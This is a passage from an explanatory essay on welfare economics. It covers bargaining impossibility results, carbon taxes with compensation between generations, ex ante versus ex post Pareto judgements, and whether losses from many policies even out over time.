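People also have reasons to misstate their gains and losses. The third person might claim to lose 8 under B in order to get a larger payment, while the first might claim to gain only 6 in order to pay less. If each expects the other to concede, they may fail to agree on a change that could have benefited everyone.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that no set of bargaining rules can fully solve this problem, even for a single sale. In the model, a seller owns an object that a buyer wants. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not to the other, and the two values are independent. Each value can fall anywhere within some range, and the ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a sale is worthwhile. Both are neutral about risk, and a dollar is worth the same to them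 whether or not they have the object.

Ideally, the rules would have three properties. The object would change hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, which gives the largest sum. Both people would take part willingly, because each expects no loss once they know their own value. No outsider would have to add money. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no rules have all three properties. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) starts from this theorem and mentions patent portfolios, labour contracts and international agreements among the things people negotiate over.

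The proof uses the revelation principle. For any bargaining rules, one can imagine a broker who asks both people for their values, works out how each would have bargained under those rules, and carries out the result. If neither had a reason to bargain differently, neither has a reason to lie to the broker. The proof therefore only needs to consider schemes in which neither person gains by lying.

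Suppose both values are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, a buyer with a value of 0.5 gets it half the time. A buyer with a value of 0.6 could pretend to have a value of 0.5, and would then get the object just as often and pay the same, but value it 0.1 more each time. To keep this buyer honest, the scheme must give them an expected gain at least 0.05 higher than that of the buyer with a value of 0.5.

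Adding up such differences in very small steps from 0 shows that a buyer with value *b* must expect a gain of at least *b*²/2, which is 0.18 for a value of 0.6. This minimum averages 1/6 over all possible buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller must expect at least 1/6 on average. Together they need 1/3, but the trades create only 1/6 on average, so an outsider has to supply the other 1/6.

In one scheme that achieves this, the buyer pays the value the seller reports, and the seller receives the value the buyer reports. Neither can improve their price by lying, so both may as well be honest. If the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.8. Each gains 0.5, but the trade creates only 0.5, so the outsider has to add the other 0.5.

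Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in this example the best voluntary scheme allows a trade only if the buyer's value is at least 1/4 above the seller's. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) compares this scheme with a fixed price of 1/2 that each side can accept or refuse.

| Scheme | When the object changes hands | Expected total gain | Share of the maximum |
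|---|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency, with a subsidy | The buyer values it more | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best voluntary scheme without a subsidy | The buyer values it more by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | The seller's value is below 1/2 and the buyer's is above | 1/8 | 75% |

An ordinary form of haggling can reach the 9/64. The buyer and seller name prices at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise the seller keeps the object. In the equilibrium that the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson found, both sides shade their prices. A seller who values the object at 0.4 asks for about 0.52, and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48. They don't trade, although both would gain at a price of 0.5.

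The losses in this example are moderate, and the trades that are lost would have gained the least, because the two values are close together. Kang and Vondrák show that if both values come from the same distribution, a fixed price equal to its average always secures at least half of the possible gains. The losses disappear as the number of buyers and sellers grows, so the theorem is a more serious obstacle to a deal between two governments than to a sale in a busy market.

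The impossibility also depends on the assumptions. If the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's highest, any price in between works. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another exception, in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade, because the two values are never nearly equal. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that full efficiency can be possible when the traders are risk-averse. An efficient scheme may use a lottery when their values are nearly equal, which is the case that causes the impossibility in the original theorem.

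Another solution is to make participation compulsory. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found schemes that are fully efficient, reward honesty and need no subsidy. But Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that, under these schemes, some people who know their own value may expect to do worse than they would without trade. A government that can force people to take part may therefore achieve the largest total utility, but it can no longer guarantee that nobody expects to lose.

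### Taxes and subsidies that leave nobody worse off

Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, study a regulator who cannot tell people or firms what to do but can tax some and subsidise others, as long as the taxes and subsidies balance. The baseline is the equilibrium without taxes or subsidies, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. The regulator wants to move everyone to a new equilibrium that maximises some measure of social welfare, such as a weighted sum, without making anyone worse off than at the baseline.

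The payments at the new equilibrium follow nearly the same formula as in the earlier proof. Each participant ends up with their baseline payoff plus a share of whatever is left over, though the shares need not be equal. This works only if the unweighted sum of payoffs is at least as large as at the baseline, even when the regulator is maximising a weighted sum. The reason is that the weights express the regulator's priorities and don't change the fact that a dollar of tax funds exactly a dollar of subsidy.

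With three or more participants, this is the only restriction that individual rationality, efficiency and a balanced budget place on the target. With two participants, a tax on one is always a subsidy to the other, so the regulator has less freedom to adjust their incentives separately. The target must also be a point where a small change in at least one participant's behaviour would not change the unweighted sum.

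One of Yan and colleagues' simulations uses a real network of 86 firms with research partnerships, in which each firm's production lowers its partners' costs. At the regulator's target, some firms earn less than at the baseline, but subsidies paid for by the others bring all 86 above it. Yan and colleagues also work out which firms need compensation when the regulator maximises the unweighted sum and the firms affect each other only weakly. A firm loses if its partners have, on average, fewer than half as many partners as it has. Six of the 86 firms are in this position.

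Giving some participants much more weight than others can also mean that nobody gains, which Yan and colleagues call the "agent priority paradox". In another simulation, four firms compete on price, and the regulator gives them weights of 1, 10, 13 and 4. Maximising the weighted sum without the restriction would reduce the firms' combined profit from 4.16 to −0.23, so the losers could not be compensated. With the restriction, combined profit stays at 4.16 and each firm ends up with exactly its baseline profit. The weighted sum does rise, but only because it counts profits before taxes and subsidies.

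All four prices also rise in that simulation, by 8% to 30%. The firms' customers pay these prices, but the guarantee does not cover them because they are not participants. The method also requires the regulator to know how each firm's profit depends on what every firm does, so it avoids Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem by assuming that the relevant information is available.

### Exchanges that depend on uncertain events

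Balanced payments cannot by themselves benefit everyone if the amounts are fixed, since at least one person has to pay, but they can if the amounts depend on uncertain events. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and Ben thinks there is a 40% chance. Ben agrees to pay Ann 10 if it rains, and Ann agrees to pay Ben 5 whether or not it rains. Ann expects to gain 6 − 5 = 1, and Ben expects to gain 5 − 4 = 1. Both prefer the deal to no deal today, even though the payments add up to zero and one of them will lose 5 tomorrow.

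Doldi, Frittelli and Maggis (2026), in *When cooperation is beneficial to all agents*, find the exact condition under which such exchanges exist. In the simplest case, the traders start with known amounts of money and have no other investments. Some exchange then benefits all of them if and only if the traders' expected values from some permitted exchange, each calculated with that trader's own probabilities, add up to more than zero. For Ann and Ben, they add up to 2.

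The traders' caution about risk limits how large a beneficial exchange can be, but not whether one exists. To construct one, Doldi and colleagues first add fixed payments, much as Endriss and colleagues do, to give every trader an equal share of the total expected gain. They then scale the whole exchange down until the risk is too small to outweigh the expected gain.

If the traders also have investments or uncertain incomes, their beliefs alone no longer determine whether both can gain from a trade. That depends on how much each would pay today for a small sum that arrives only if a certain event happens, which in turn depends on their beliefs, their caution and what they can already buy. In one example, two investors agree that eight scenarios are equally likely, but each can trade only one stock, and the two stocks are different. The first would pay 0.50 for a claim that pays 1 in either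 of two scenarios, while the second values it at only 0.352. If the second sells a small amount of it to the first at 0.426, both gain.

Such opportunities are common because two traders' valuations rarely match exactly. But there are none if each trader can already insure against every event in their own market and the group cannot make a riskless profit by pooling its trades. Each trader's valuations then equal market prices, leaving no differences from which everyone could gain.

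## Carbon taxes with and without compensation

A carbon tax makes coal, oil and gas more expensive in proportion to the carbon dioxide they release. People start paying it at once, but most of the benefit comes generations later, because carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere extremely slowly. This makes compensation harder than in the earlier examples, since many of the people who gain are not yet alive to compensate those who pay the tax. In this section, utility means well-being, which the models calculate from how much people consume.

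### Two ways to choose the tax

Since 1979 the economist William Nordhaus, and many who followed him, have chosen climate policies by imagining a planner for the whole world who maximises a discounted sum of utilities, in which later years have smaller weights. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, a unit of utility in 100 years has a weight of about 0.226. Suppose a tax lowers the utility of people alive today by 1 unit and raises the utility of people a century from now by 5 units. The discounted sum rises by 5 × 0.226 − 1, or about 0.13, so the planner adopts the tax even though it makes people alive today worse off.

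The other approach is to find a carbon tax, together with payments between generations, that makes every generation better off than under "business as usual", a future without climate policy. The planner's sum does not depend on that baseline. Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win* that such a planner would use carbon policy to shift consumption between generations even if carbon did no damage.

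Their model, published in 2021, treats the world as one region with 55 overlapping generations, each of which cares only about its own consumption. With Nordhaus's estimate of climate damage, the best tax starts at $30 and rises by 1.5% a year. Without compensation, people now alive lose the equivalent of up to 0.84% of their yearly consumption, while some later generations gain the equivalent of up to 7.54%.

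With payments, every generation gains 0.73%. Early generations receive up to 1.2% of their lifetime consumption and later ones pay up to 8.1%. The tax is the same in both cases. Kotlikoff and colleagues also get this tax when they replace the selfish generations with a single immortal household, which maximises a discounted sum much as the planner does. So with these figures, whether living people gain or lose depends only on the payments. With a different discount rate or much larger damage, the two approaches also lead to different taxes, and a century from now one can be four times the other.

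*Carbon Pricing and Inequality* (Bigio, Känzig and colleagues, 2025) estimates that when existing carbon pricing raises energy prices by 1%, the average household loses about 0.5% of three years' consumption, mainly through lower earnings. Younger, poorer and less educated households lose the most, especially in Southern and Eastern Europe.

### A model with 18 regions

Treating the world as a single region hides large differences between countries. *Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?* (Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues, 2021; revised November 2023; published in a journal in 2024) divides the world into 18 regions, each with 80 overlapping generations. In its model, regions are most productive at an average temperature of 11.6°C, so warming helps Canada and Russia and harms India, which is already much hotter than that.

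Each year's tax equals the *social cost of carbon*, the present value of all future damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. To find the payments, Kotlikoff and colleagues guess a percentage gain and work out what each generation in each region would have to pay or receive to gain exactly that much. They raise the guess if the payments are worth more than the receipts, counting interest, and lower it if the payments are worth less, until the two balance. This is the rule for balanced payments from the last section, applied over centuries.

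The table shows their results for severe climate damage, which at its worst would cut world output by 16.7% under business as usual.

| Policy | Starting tax per ton | Gain or loss | Largest payment, as a share of lifetime consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax without payments | $111.70 | −18.0% to +47.6% | none |
| Equal gain for everyone | $87.50 | +4.3% | 39.9% |
| Equal gain for future generations only | $101.90 | 0 for people now alive, +7.7% for the rest | 38.2% |
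| Equal gain, with payments capped at 10% | $91.40 | +4.0% to +35.6% | 10% |

Under the second policy, the tax rises by 1.4% a year. In an April 2023 draft by Kotlikoff and colleagues, it started at $100 and rose by 1.5%, with the same gain of 4.3%. The difference hardly matters, because a tax that starts at $97 and rises by 1.5% also produces that gain.

The starting tax is lower with payments because they raise interest rates. Early generations receive money that later ones repay, so people hold debt instead of investing in productive capital, and the long-run interest rate rises from 2.9% to 4.2%. At the higher rate, $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $1.60 today instead of about $5.70, which justifies a lower tax. The best tax here depends on how people share the gains, which it would not do with transferable utility.

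### Who receives and who pays

Under the policy of equal gains, current and near-term generations in Russia, Eastern Europe and the former Soviet states of Central Asia receive the most, about 15% of consumption. Producers there use a lot of fossil fuel, and energy costs would rise sharply. Indians born after 2200 pay the most, roughly 40% of their lifetime consumption. People born far in the future in Brazil, the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa pay about 30%, and those in the United States and China almost 15%.

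Someone who pays 40% can still come out ahead, because the tax prevents so much damage. Suppose an Indian born in 2200 would consume 100 without climate policy and 146 with the tax, a gain close to the largest in the model. After paying 42, they would still consume 104, and the payment would be about 40% of that.

Even so, Kotlikoff and colleagues ask why India should subsidise far richer regions that do more of the polluting. They answer that Indians gain by the same percentage as everyone else. This is true, but it doesn't settle whether equal percentages are a fair way to share the gains. Infinitely many other divisions would also leave everyone better off.

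The cap on payments gives one of them. If nobody pays more than 10% of lifetime consumption, the Indian generation that benefits most gains 35.6% instead of 4.3%, and everyone else still gains at least 4.0%. The cap reduces other people's gains only slightly, partly because the payments it removes are far in the future. At an interest rate of 4%, a dollar paid in 200 years can finance only about 0.04 cents of compensation today.

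Payments between people who are alive at the same time would not be enough. Without compensation, many early generations lose in nine of the 18 regions, including China, India, Russia and the United Kingdom, and nobody born around the start of the policy gains enough to make up their losses. Budolfson (2021), in *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change*, finds the same problem in a regional model by Nordhaus. Under the best worldwide carbon tax, every region's output is lower until nearly 2100 than with no policy. The legal scholars Eric Posner, David Weisbach and Cass Sunstein had suggested that poor countries threatened by climate change could pay rich ones to cut emissions. In Nordhaus's model, such payments cannot make all living people better off, because there is no gain to share yet.

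### How robust is the gain?

The 4.3% gain assumes severe damage, the case Kotlikoff and colleagues emphasise because their model leaves out sudden climate shocks. In their mildest case, where damage peaks at 4.4% of world output, the equal gain is only 0.6%. Other assumptions matter less. If clean energy can replace fossil fuels only gradually over nine decades, the gain in the severe case is still 4.2%.

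A delay of 20 years reduces the gain from 4.3% to 2.8%. Incomplete participation reduces it even more. If every region except China joins and the members set the tax according to their own damage, they gain 1.6%, partly because their tax lowers the world price of fossil fuels and non-members burn more.

The most serious doubt is whether later generations would pay. An international body such as the International Monetary Fund could borrow money to compensate people now and tax later generations to repay the debt. But by the time those taxes are due, earlier generations will already have cut their emissions, so later generations could refuse to pay and still benefit from the cuts. Kotlikoff and colleagues conclude that the policy of equal gains is extremely unlikely to succeed, so they propose the cap. The cap makes refusal less tempting, but an Indian born in 2200 would still be better off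 keeping the 10%.

### Climate policy without sacrifice

Broome and Foley (2016), in *A World Climate Bank*, argue from economic theory that controlling climate change need not cost anyone anything. They imagine that industry on Windward Island covers Leeward Island in smog. Cleaner air would be worth more to the Leeward Islanders than it would cost the Windward Islanders, but the wind is too strong for Leeward to send anything back as payment. If Windward regularly floats gifts down to Leeward, however, it can emit less and compensate itself by keeping some of the gifts.

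The living are in a similar position, because they leave later generations roads, cities and natural resources as well as greenhouse gases. They could build fewer roads and more wind farms while consuming as much as before. Later generations would inherit less conventional capital, but the cleaner atmosphere would more than make up for it. Pensions are another way to compensate the living. If young people pay the old more now and receive more from the next generation when they retire, resources pass back from later generations to people they will never meet.

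To put this into practice, Broome and Foley propose a World Climate Bank that would sell bonds lasting as long as 300 years. Investors who bought them would put less money into conventional projects. The bank would spend the proceeds on green investment and on compensating people who lose from higher energy prices. It would also pay the owners of fossil fuels to leave them in the ground, but only what the reserves are really worth. Broome and Foley think this is less than the market price, because burning all the known reserves would destroy the economy that is supposed to pay for them.

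They agree with Nordhaus and the economist Nicholas Stern that the ideal policy would instead have living people consume less. But they conclude from decades of climate negotiations that governments will not agree to that, and that a policy with no losers has a better chance.

Lawlor (2016), in *The Absurdity of Economists' Sacrifice-free Solutions to Climate Change*, replies that theory alone cannot show that compensation will be enough. People often demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. They also need something to spend the compensation on, and many of the things they value, such as foreign holidays, cause emissions. Whether enough attractive alternatives exist is an empirical question.

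Lawlor's criticism is fair when applied to an argument without numbers. The 18-region model provides numbers, but they only partly address the criticism. The model has a single consumer good, so consuming more of other things can always compensate a person for giving up flying, and the people in it do not weigh losses more heavily than gains.

### Should polluters receive compensation?

Many people object that someone who harms others has no claim to be paid for stopping. Suppose the Windward Islanders have a utility of 10 and the Leeward Islanders 4 while the smog continues, and 9 and 8 without it. If Leeward can pay Windward 2 for clean air, the utilities become 11 and 6, and both islands are better off than with the smog. But if Leeward was entitled to clean air all along, it has lost 2 and Windward has gained 2 by threatening to pollute. The climate models that use business as usual as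 their baseline likewise assume that people may demand payment to stop polluting.

Broome and Foley accept most of this objection. If a man unjustly harms you every day and you pay him to stop, you both end up better off, but the injustice remains. They say that emitters have no right to compensation and that most of the gains should go to the poor and to people who have emitted little. They would pay polluters only because powerful countries will otherwise refuse to act.

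That is a claim about politics, and there may be other ways to get those countries to act. Budolfson observes that a government's interests depend on what other governments do. If countries with a carbon tax put tariffs on goods from countries without one, a country that loses by adopting the tax may lose more by refusing. He admits that such threats can fail if the targeted countries are likely to retaliate. He therefore suggests a treaty that requires no costly cuts at first and tightens every year.

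The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius also doubts that climate policy needs everyone's agreement. In his reply to a later version of the proposal, printed in the 2022 report *A World Climate Bank*, he notes that universal suffrage did not have everyone's agreement either. He calls paying off fossil-fuel interests "morally repugnant", though perhaps necessary to avoid catastrophe. He adds that national governments could pay them off more cheaply than a new bank could, because governments can threaten owners with nationalisation if they refuse.

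However, compensating living people does not always favour the rich. Budolfson notes that a high carbon price also hurts very poor people today, while most people in the future will probably be richer. He conjectures that shifting the cost to future people could therefore raise total well-being and might even be fairer. Whether it did would depend on which future people paid. In the 18-region model without a cap, Indians pay a larger share of their consumption than Americans of the same generation, who are richer.

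### When a policy changes who is born

Climate policy affects which people meet and when they have children, so over time it changes who exists. Broome explains in *Efficiency and future generations* that the usual Pareto test then fails, because it compares how the same people fare under two policies. Most people born in 2200 under a carbon tax might never have existed without it, and if so, they cannot be better off than they would otherwise have been.

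In the 2022 report, Broome and Foley therefore changed the test so that a policy passes if it makes some existing people better off and none worse off, and leaves future people resources at least as good as before. Arrhenius objects that the same total resources, shared among a much larger population, could leave each person with very little. Deciding which combinations of resources and population are "at least as good" takes a moral judgement, which the appeal to everyone's self-interest was meant to avoid.

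The 18-region model assumes the same population size with and without the tax, so it avoids comparing populations of different sizes. But by 2200 the policy could have changed which people are born. The 4.3% gain for each generation in each region therefore means that whoever is born in a given place and year will be better off than whoever would have been born there without the policy.

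## Expected gains and actual losses

People usually have to judge a policy before they know how it will affect them. Everyone can therefore have reason to want a policy that is bound to harm somebody. Economists call a judgement *ex ante* if it rests on people's prospects beforehand, and *ex post* if it rests on what each person finally gets. A change is an ex ante Pareto improvement if it raises somebody's expected utility and lowers nobody's. It is an ex post Pareto improvement if, whatever happens, somebody ends up better off than they would have been without it and nobody ends up worse off. Unless otherwise stated, utility in this section represents preferences between lotteries and is measured on the same scale for everyone.

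Uncertainty alone does not make a larger total good for everyone. Suppose the group in the three-person example can adopt a policy with an even chance of leading to B, with utilities (14, 8, 1), or C, with utilities (12, 6, 4). The expected utilities are (13, 7, 2.5), which add up to 22.5. The totals of B and C are 23 and 22, so the expected total is also 22.5. The two figures always match, even if one person's good luck is another's bad luck, because adding averages gives the same result as averaging sums. Maximising the expected total therefore means maximising the sum of expected utilities, which can rise while one person's expected utility falls. Here the third person's falls from 5 to 2.5.

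### Equal chances of every position

The result changes if the three people draw lots for the positions. Under B the positions are worth 14, 8 and 1, so each person expects a third of 23, or about 7.67. Each expects 7.33 from C and 6 from A, and each starts with 5. All three now prefer B, the option with the largest total.

This works for any number of people. If each of *n* people is equally likely to end up in any of the *n* positions, each person's expected utility is the total divided by *n*. The option with the largest total therefore gives everyone the largest expected utility, which makes it the best option for each person ex ante.

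One person still ends up with 1 and would then rather go back to 5, so the arrangement works only if all three commit before the lots are drawn. It also requires that each position be worth the same to whoever takes it. A city can draw lots to decide whose street gets a new bus depot, but if the fumes mainly harm one resident with asthma, the draw does not give everyone the same chance of serious harm.

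### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi argued that we should judge policies as if they assigned people's positions by lot, though few do. In his argument, which Greaves traces to a 1953 article, an observer compares states of society without knowing which member they will be, and with an equal chance of being each one. As Weymark describes it, the observer imagines having another person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi took this to be the moral point of view, since it gives everyone's interests equal weight. An observer who maximises expected utility will choose the state with the largest total utility.

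The philosopher John Rawls also asked what people would choose if they did not know who they would be, but he concluded that they would choose the option that is best for the worst-off person. In the three-person example, they would choose A. Greaves points out that Harsanyi's observer follows standard decision theory, while Rawls relies on a highly unusual rule for choosing under uncertainty.

The observer's equal chance is imaginary. The third person in the example never had a chance of getting the 14 that goes to the first, so B does not raise their expected utility as a real draw would. The economist Peter Diamond illustrated the difference in 1967. Suppose Ann and Ben both need a medicine, but there is only one dose, which would do either of them the same good. The expected total is the same whether Ann is given the dose or a coin toss decides who gets it, so Harsanyi's observer is indifferent.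 Many people think the toss is better because it gives Ben a chance.

People also know a good deal about their own positions. A landowner in 1846 knew that repealing the Corn Laws would lower his rents, and imagining himself as a labourer would have taught him nothing about his own prospects. Harsanyi could accept this, because he meant the observer to explain moral judgement, not to predict what each person will gain. But then the argument supports the largest total only as an impartial choice and gives the landowner no reason to think that he will benefit.

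Even when the chances are real and the same for everyone, people with different attitudes to risk can prefer different options. Suppose the numbers in the example measure well-being, and the three people draw lots but differ in how cautious they are. Someone who cares only about average well-being would choose B. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of well-being ranks the options by the product of the three numbers, which is 288 for C, 216 for A, 125 for the start and 112 for B. This person would choose C, and would rather stay at the start than draw lots for B. Someone as cautious as Rawls's rule requires would choose A. Equal chances therefore lead everyone to prefer the largest total only if the numbers already include everyone's attitude to risk.

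### A vaccine with rare fatal side effects

Many public health measures give everyone a real chance of gaining and a small chance of losing badly. Imagine a disease that will kill one in every 1,000 people in a population of a million. A vaccine prevents the disease completely but kills one recipient in 100,000, and nobody can tell in advance who would die from the disease or from the vaccine. If everyone is vaccinated, about ten people die instead of about 1,000.

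Vaccinating everyone is an ex ante Pareto improvement because it cuts each person's risk of death by 99%. It is not an ex post Pareto improvement, because each of the ten people the vaccine killed had a 99.9% chance of surviving without it, so at least some of them would almost certainly have lived.

The case for judging ex ante is that each of the million, thinking only of themselves, would choose the vaccine. Nobody sacrificed the ten for the others' benefit in the way that B sacrifices the third person, because the risk was worth taking for their own sake. A rule against any ex post loss would leave about 1,000 people in this example to die to spare ten. It would also forbid most surgery, as well as ambulances, which sometimes hit pedestrians.

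Those who judge ex post reply that people live with outcomes, not prospects. The harm is also close to certain for the population, even though it is unlikely for each member. With a million recipients, the chance that the vaccine kills nobody is about 1 in 22,000, so an official who approves it can be almost certain that it will kill some of them, without knowing which ones.

The ex ante argument depends heavily on that ignorance. If a blood test could identify the ten, the vaccine would no longer improve their prospects, and the right policy would be to test everyone and exempt those ten. An official who refused to pay for a cheap test could not defend the deaths by saying that everyone's prospects had looked good. An ex ante gain is a weaker justification when better information was easy to get.

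People who care about equality have a further reason to look at outcomes. Suppose Ann and Ben can have a well-being of 4.9 each, or toss a coin to decide who gets 10 and who gets 0. If they are neutral about risk, both prefer the toss, since each expects 5. But whichever way the coin lands, one gets 10 and the other gets 0, which someone who cares enough about equality thinks is worse than 4.9 each. Such a person would refuse the toss if they knew how the coin would land, so it seems odd for them to accept it just because they don't know. Greaves cites an argument of this kind by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, from a chapter whose title begins "Decide as you would with full information!"

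The ex ante view seems right for the vaccine. The risk is real, but it is the same for everyone as far as anybody can tell, and taking the vaccine makes each person far safer. The ex post view still matters in practice, because the families of the ten have a strong claim to help from those who gained.

### Will the losers from one policy gain from others?

A single policy may harm someone, but governments adopt thousands of policies, and gains from some may offset losses from others. Hicks used this point in 1941 to defend reforms without compensation. He argued that if a community consistently chose efficient policies, nearly everyone in it would very probably be better off after enough time. *Does dynamic market competition with technological innovation leave no one behind?* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2025) describes how the economist Max Corden later named this idea "Hicksian optimism". Corden's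 version was stronger, since he expected that everyone would probably gain eventually.

The arithmetic behind the claim is sound under some conditions. Suppose each project gives a person a gain of 3 or a loss of 2 with equal chance, independently of all other projects. The expected gain is 0.5 per project, and the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is 2.5. Over *n* projects, the expected total gain is 0.5*n*, but the standard deviation of the total is only 2.5 times the square root of *n*, because good and bad luck partly cancel out.

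After 100 projects, the average total is +50 and the standard deviation is 25, so a person is behind only if their total is more than two standard deviations below the average. By the normal approximation, this is true of about 2.3% of people. The exact figures are 1.8% behind and another 1.1% exactly where they began. After 400 projects, a person is behind only if their total is more than four standard deviations below the average, which happens to about 3 people in 100,000.

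Now suppose a tenth of the population has worse odds. Each of them has a 30% chance of gaining 3 from a project and otherwise loses 2, an average loss of 0.5 per project.

| | After 1 project | After 100 | After 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people: average result | +0.5 | +50 | +200 |
| Most people: share behind | 50% | about 2.3% | about 0.003% |
| The unlucky tenth: average result | −0.5 | −50 | −200 |
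| The unlucky tenth: share behind | 70% | about 98% | over 99.99% |

Each project still raises the expected total by 0.4 per person. But repeating the projects, which leaves nearly everyone else better off, makes the loss to this tenth of the population larger and more certain. Repetition can be expected to benefit everyone only if each person's own average is positive, and a positive average for the whole population does not show that.

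Even in the favourable case, well over a thousand people in a country of 60 million would still be behind after 400 projects. A post on Econlib (2009) calls the long-run claim that everyone gains crazy, because "everyone" includes people with very unusual preferences who are already extremely satisfied. Bet On It's *Everyone Gains* adds that some losers die before their gains arrive, and that not all of them have children who could benefit instead. It also rejects the weaker claim that everyone gains in expectation, because some of the losers from any real change are highly predictable.

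### The conditions for evening out

In *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, Zerbe and Scott use simulations to defend the long-run argument. They think cost-benefit analysis should rest on it instead of on the possibility of compensation. In their simulated society, the government carries out only projects whose benefits exceed their costs. It picks each project's beneficiaries at random and divides the cost in proportion to the federal income tax that Americans in each bracket pay.

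After about 20 projects, roughly 90% of people are ahead. The share is barely higher after 100 projects, as one would expect if the remaining tenth lose on average. The top tenth of earners pay about 70% of the costs but are no more likely than others to benefit. When Zerbe and Scott instead charge everyone the same amount, the share who gain rises to nearly 100%.

Zerbe and Scott's result holds even when many forecasts are wrong. If 40% of the chosen projects turn out to cost more than they are worth, an average of 78% of people still come out ahead. The result depends more on the assumption that a person's wins and losses are independent from one project to the next. To relax it, Zerbe and Scott let each win raise a person's chance of winning the next project and each loss lower it. At least nine in ten people came out ahead in 91% of the simulations when the adjustment was below 10%, but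 in only 60% of them when adjustments of up to 30% were included.

Zerbe (2020), in *The Consent Justification for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, claims that all "tend to gain" across a set of projects, which is more cautious than the earlier title. Zerbe (2023), in *A Foundation for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, proposes dropping the Kaldor-Hicks test and relying on this tendency instead. That would be an improvement where the tendency exists, because it would replace a hypothetical payment with actual later gains.

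Liscow's *Is Efficiency Biased?* gives a reason to doubt that everyone can always expect to gain. Suppose a park costs $1 million. Residents of a rich neighbourhood would pay $2 million for one and residents of a poor neighbourhood would pay $500,000, although a park would add equally to well-being in both. A city that compares willingness to pay with cost builds only in the rich neighbourhood. If it builds ten parks this way and the two neighbourhoods split the bill equally, the poor one pays $5 million and gets no parks.

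Other policies have no such bias. If a factory's smoke costs a laundry $1 in profit, the owner will pay up to $1 to stop it, whether rich or poor. Liscow thinks it plausible that the effects of neutral policies even out over time, but not that they do so under policies that systematically favour people who can pay more. The argument assumes that taxes and benefits do not later make up the difference, which Liscow admits is an open empirical question.

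The long-run argument also works only if losses are small. DeMartino (2015), in *Harming Irreparably*, quotes the economist Mitchell Polinsky, who in 1972 stated the assumption that no loss would be large enough to bankrupt a person and end their part in the "game". Without that assumption, repetition can make things worse. If each project has a 1-in-1,000 chance of permanently ruining any given person, 400 projects will ruin about a third of the population.

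DeMartino's deeper objection is that later gains cannot make up for some harms. He lists death, loss of self-respect, the break-up of a community and the destruction of a valued way of life among the harms that economic reforms can cause. Cheaper food in later years does not compensate a family that lost a child after a reform closed the local hospital.

The economist Deirdre McCloskey, whom DeMartino quotes at length, asks whether we would rather be born into a society that forbids every innovation that harms anyone and stays at $3 a day, or one that allows such innovations and reaches $137. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to ban all uncompensated losses. But it does not show that the blacksmiths and weavers who lost their trades were better off in the end, and the richer society McCloskey has in mind may include a safety net like Norway's, which would compensate some of the losers.

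Many of those who gain from past innovation were born after those who lost from it had died. Xu and Yoshihara therefore study the claim in a model with overlapping generations, in which each person works when young and retires when old while technology improves. They ask whether any method of allocating goods can guarantee that, eventually, every later generation is better off than the first. They prove that no method can if it is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than they could be on their own, and competitive markets are among the methods that fail.

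So a government cannot assume that losses will even out just because it adopts many good policies. It can track who has lost so far, and Zerbe and Scott suggest choosing later projects that benefit those people. They also warn of a downward spiral in which poor people who bear the cost of one project have less money to pay for the next, so officials record an even smaller benefit to them.

### When both sides expect to win a bet

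The calculations so far have used probabilities that everyone agrees on. When people disagree, as Ann and Ben did about the chance of rain, both sides can expect to gain from payments that add up to zero.

Suppose they now bet 10 on an election, with Ann 80% sure that the government will win and Ben 80% sure that it will lose. Each expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If money is worth the same to both of them whoever wins, the bet is an ex ante Pareto improvement according to their own beliefs. Their expected gains add up to 12, but one of them will lose exactly what the other wins.

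The sum of expected utilities no longer matches the expected total because Ann and Ben use different probabilities. If both put the government's chance at *p*, Ann would expect 20*p* − 10 and Ben would expect 10 − 20*p*. These add up to zero for every *p*, so at most one of them could expect to gain.

The case for voluntary trade usually rests on differences in taste. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap and both are better off. In another example, Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one third. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if it does and Bill will get both if it doesn't.

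The two trades are mathematically identical, but Alice and Bob can both gain without either being mistaken, whereas Ann and Bill cannot both be right about the chance of expensive oil. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called agreement like Ann and Bill's "spurious unanimity". In work with Claude d'Aspremont that Greaves cites, he argued that people are sovereign over their tastes but that their beliefs about facts do not deserve the same deference.

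### A test that excludes bets

Gilboa and colleagues propose a stricter test. As before, everyone affected by a change must prefer it given their own beliefs. There must also be a single belief that, if they all held it, would lead them all to prefer the change. No one involved needs to actually hold this belief.

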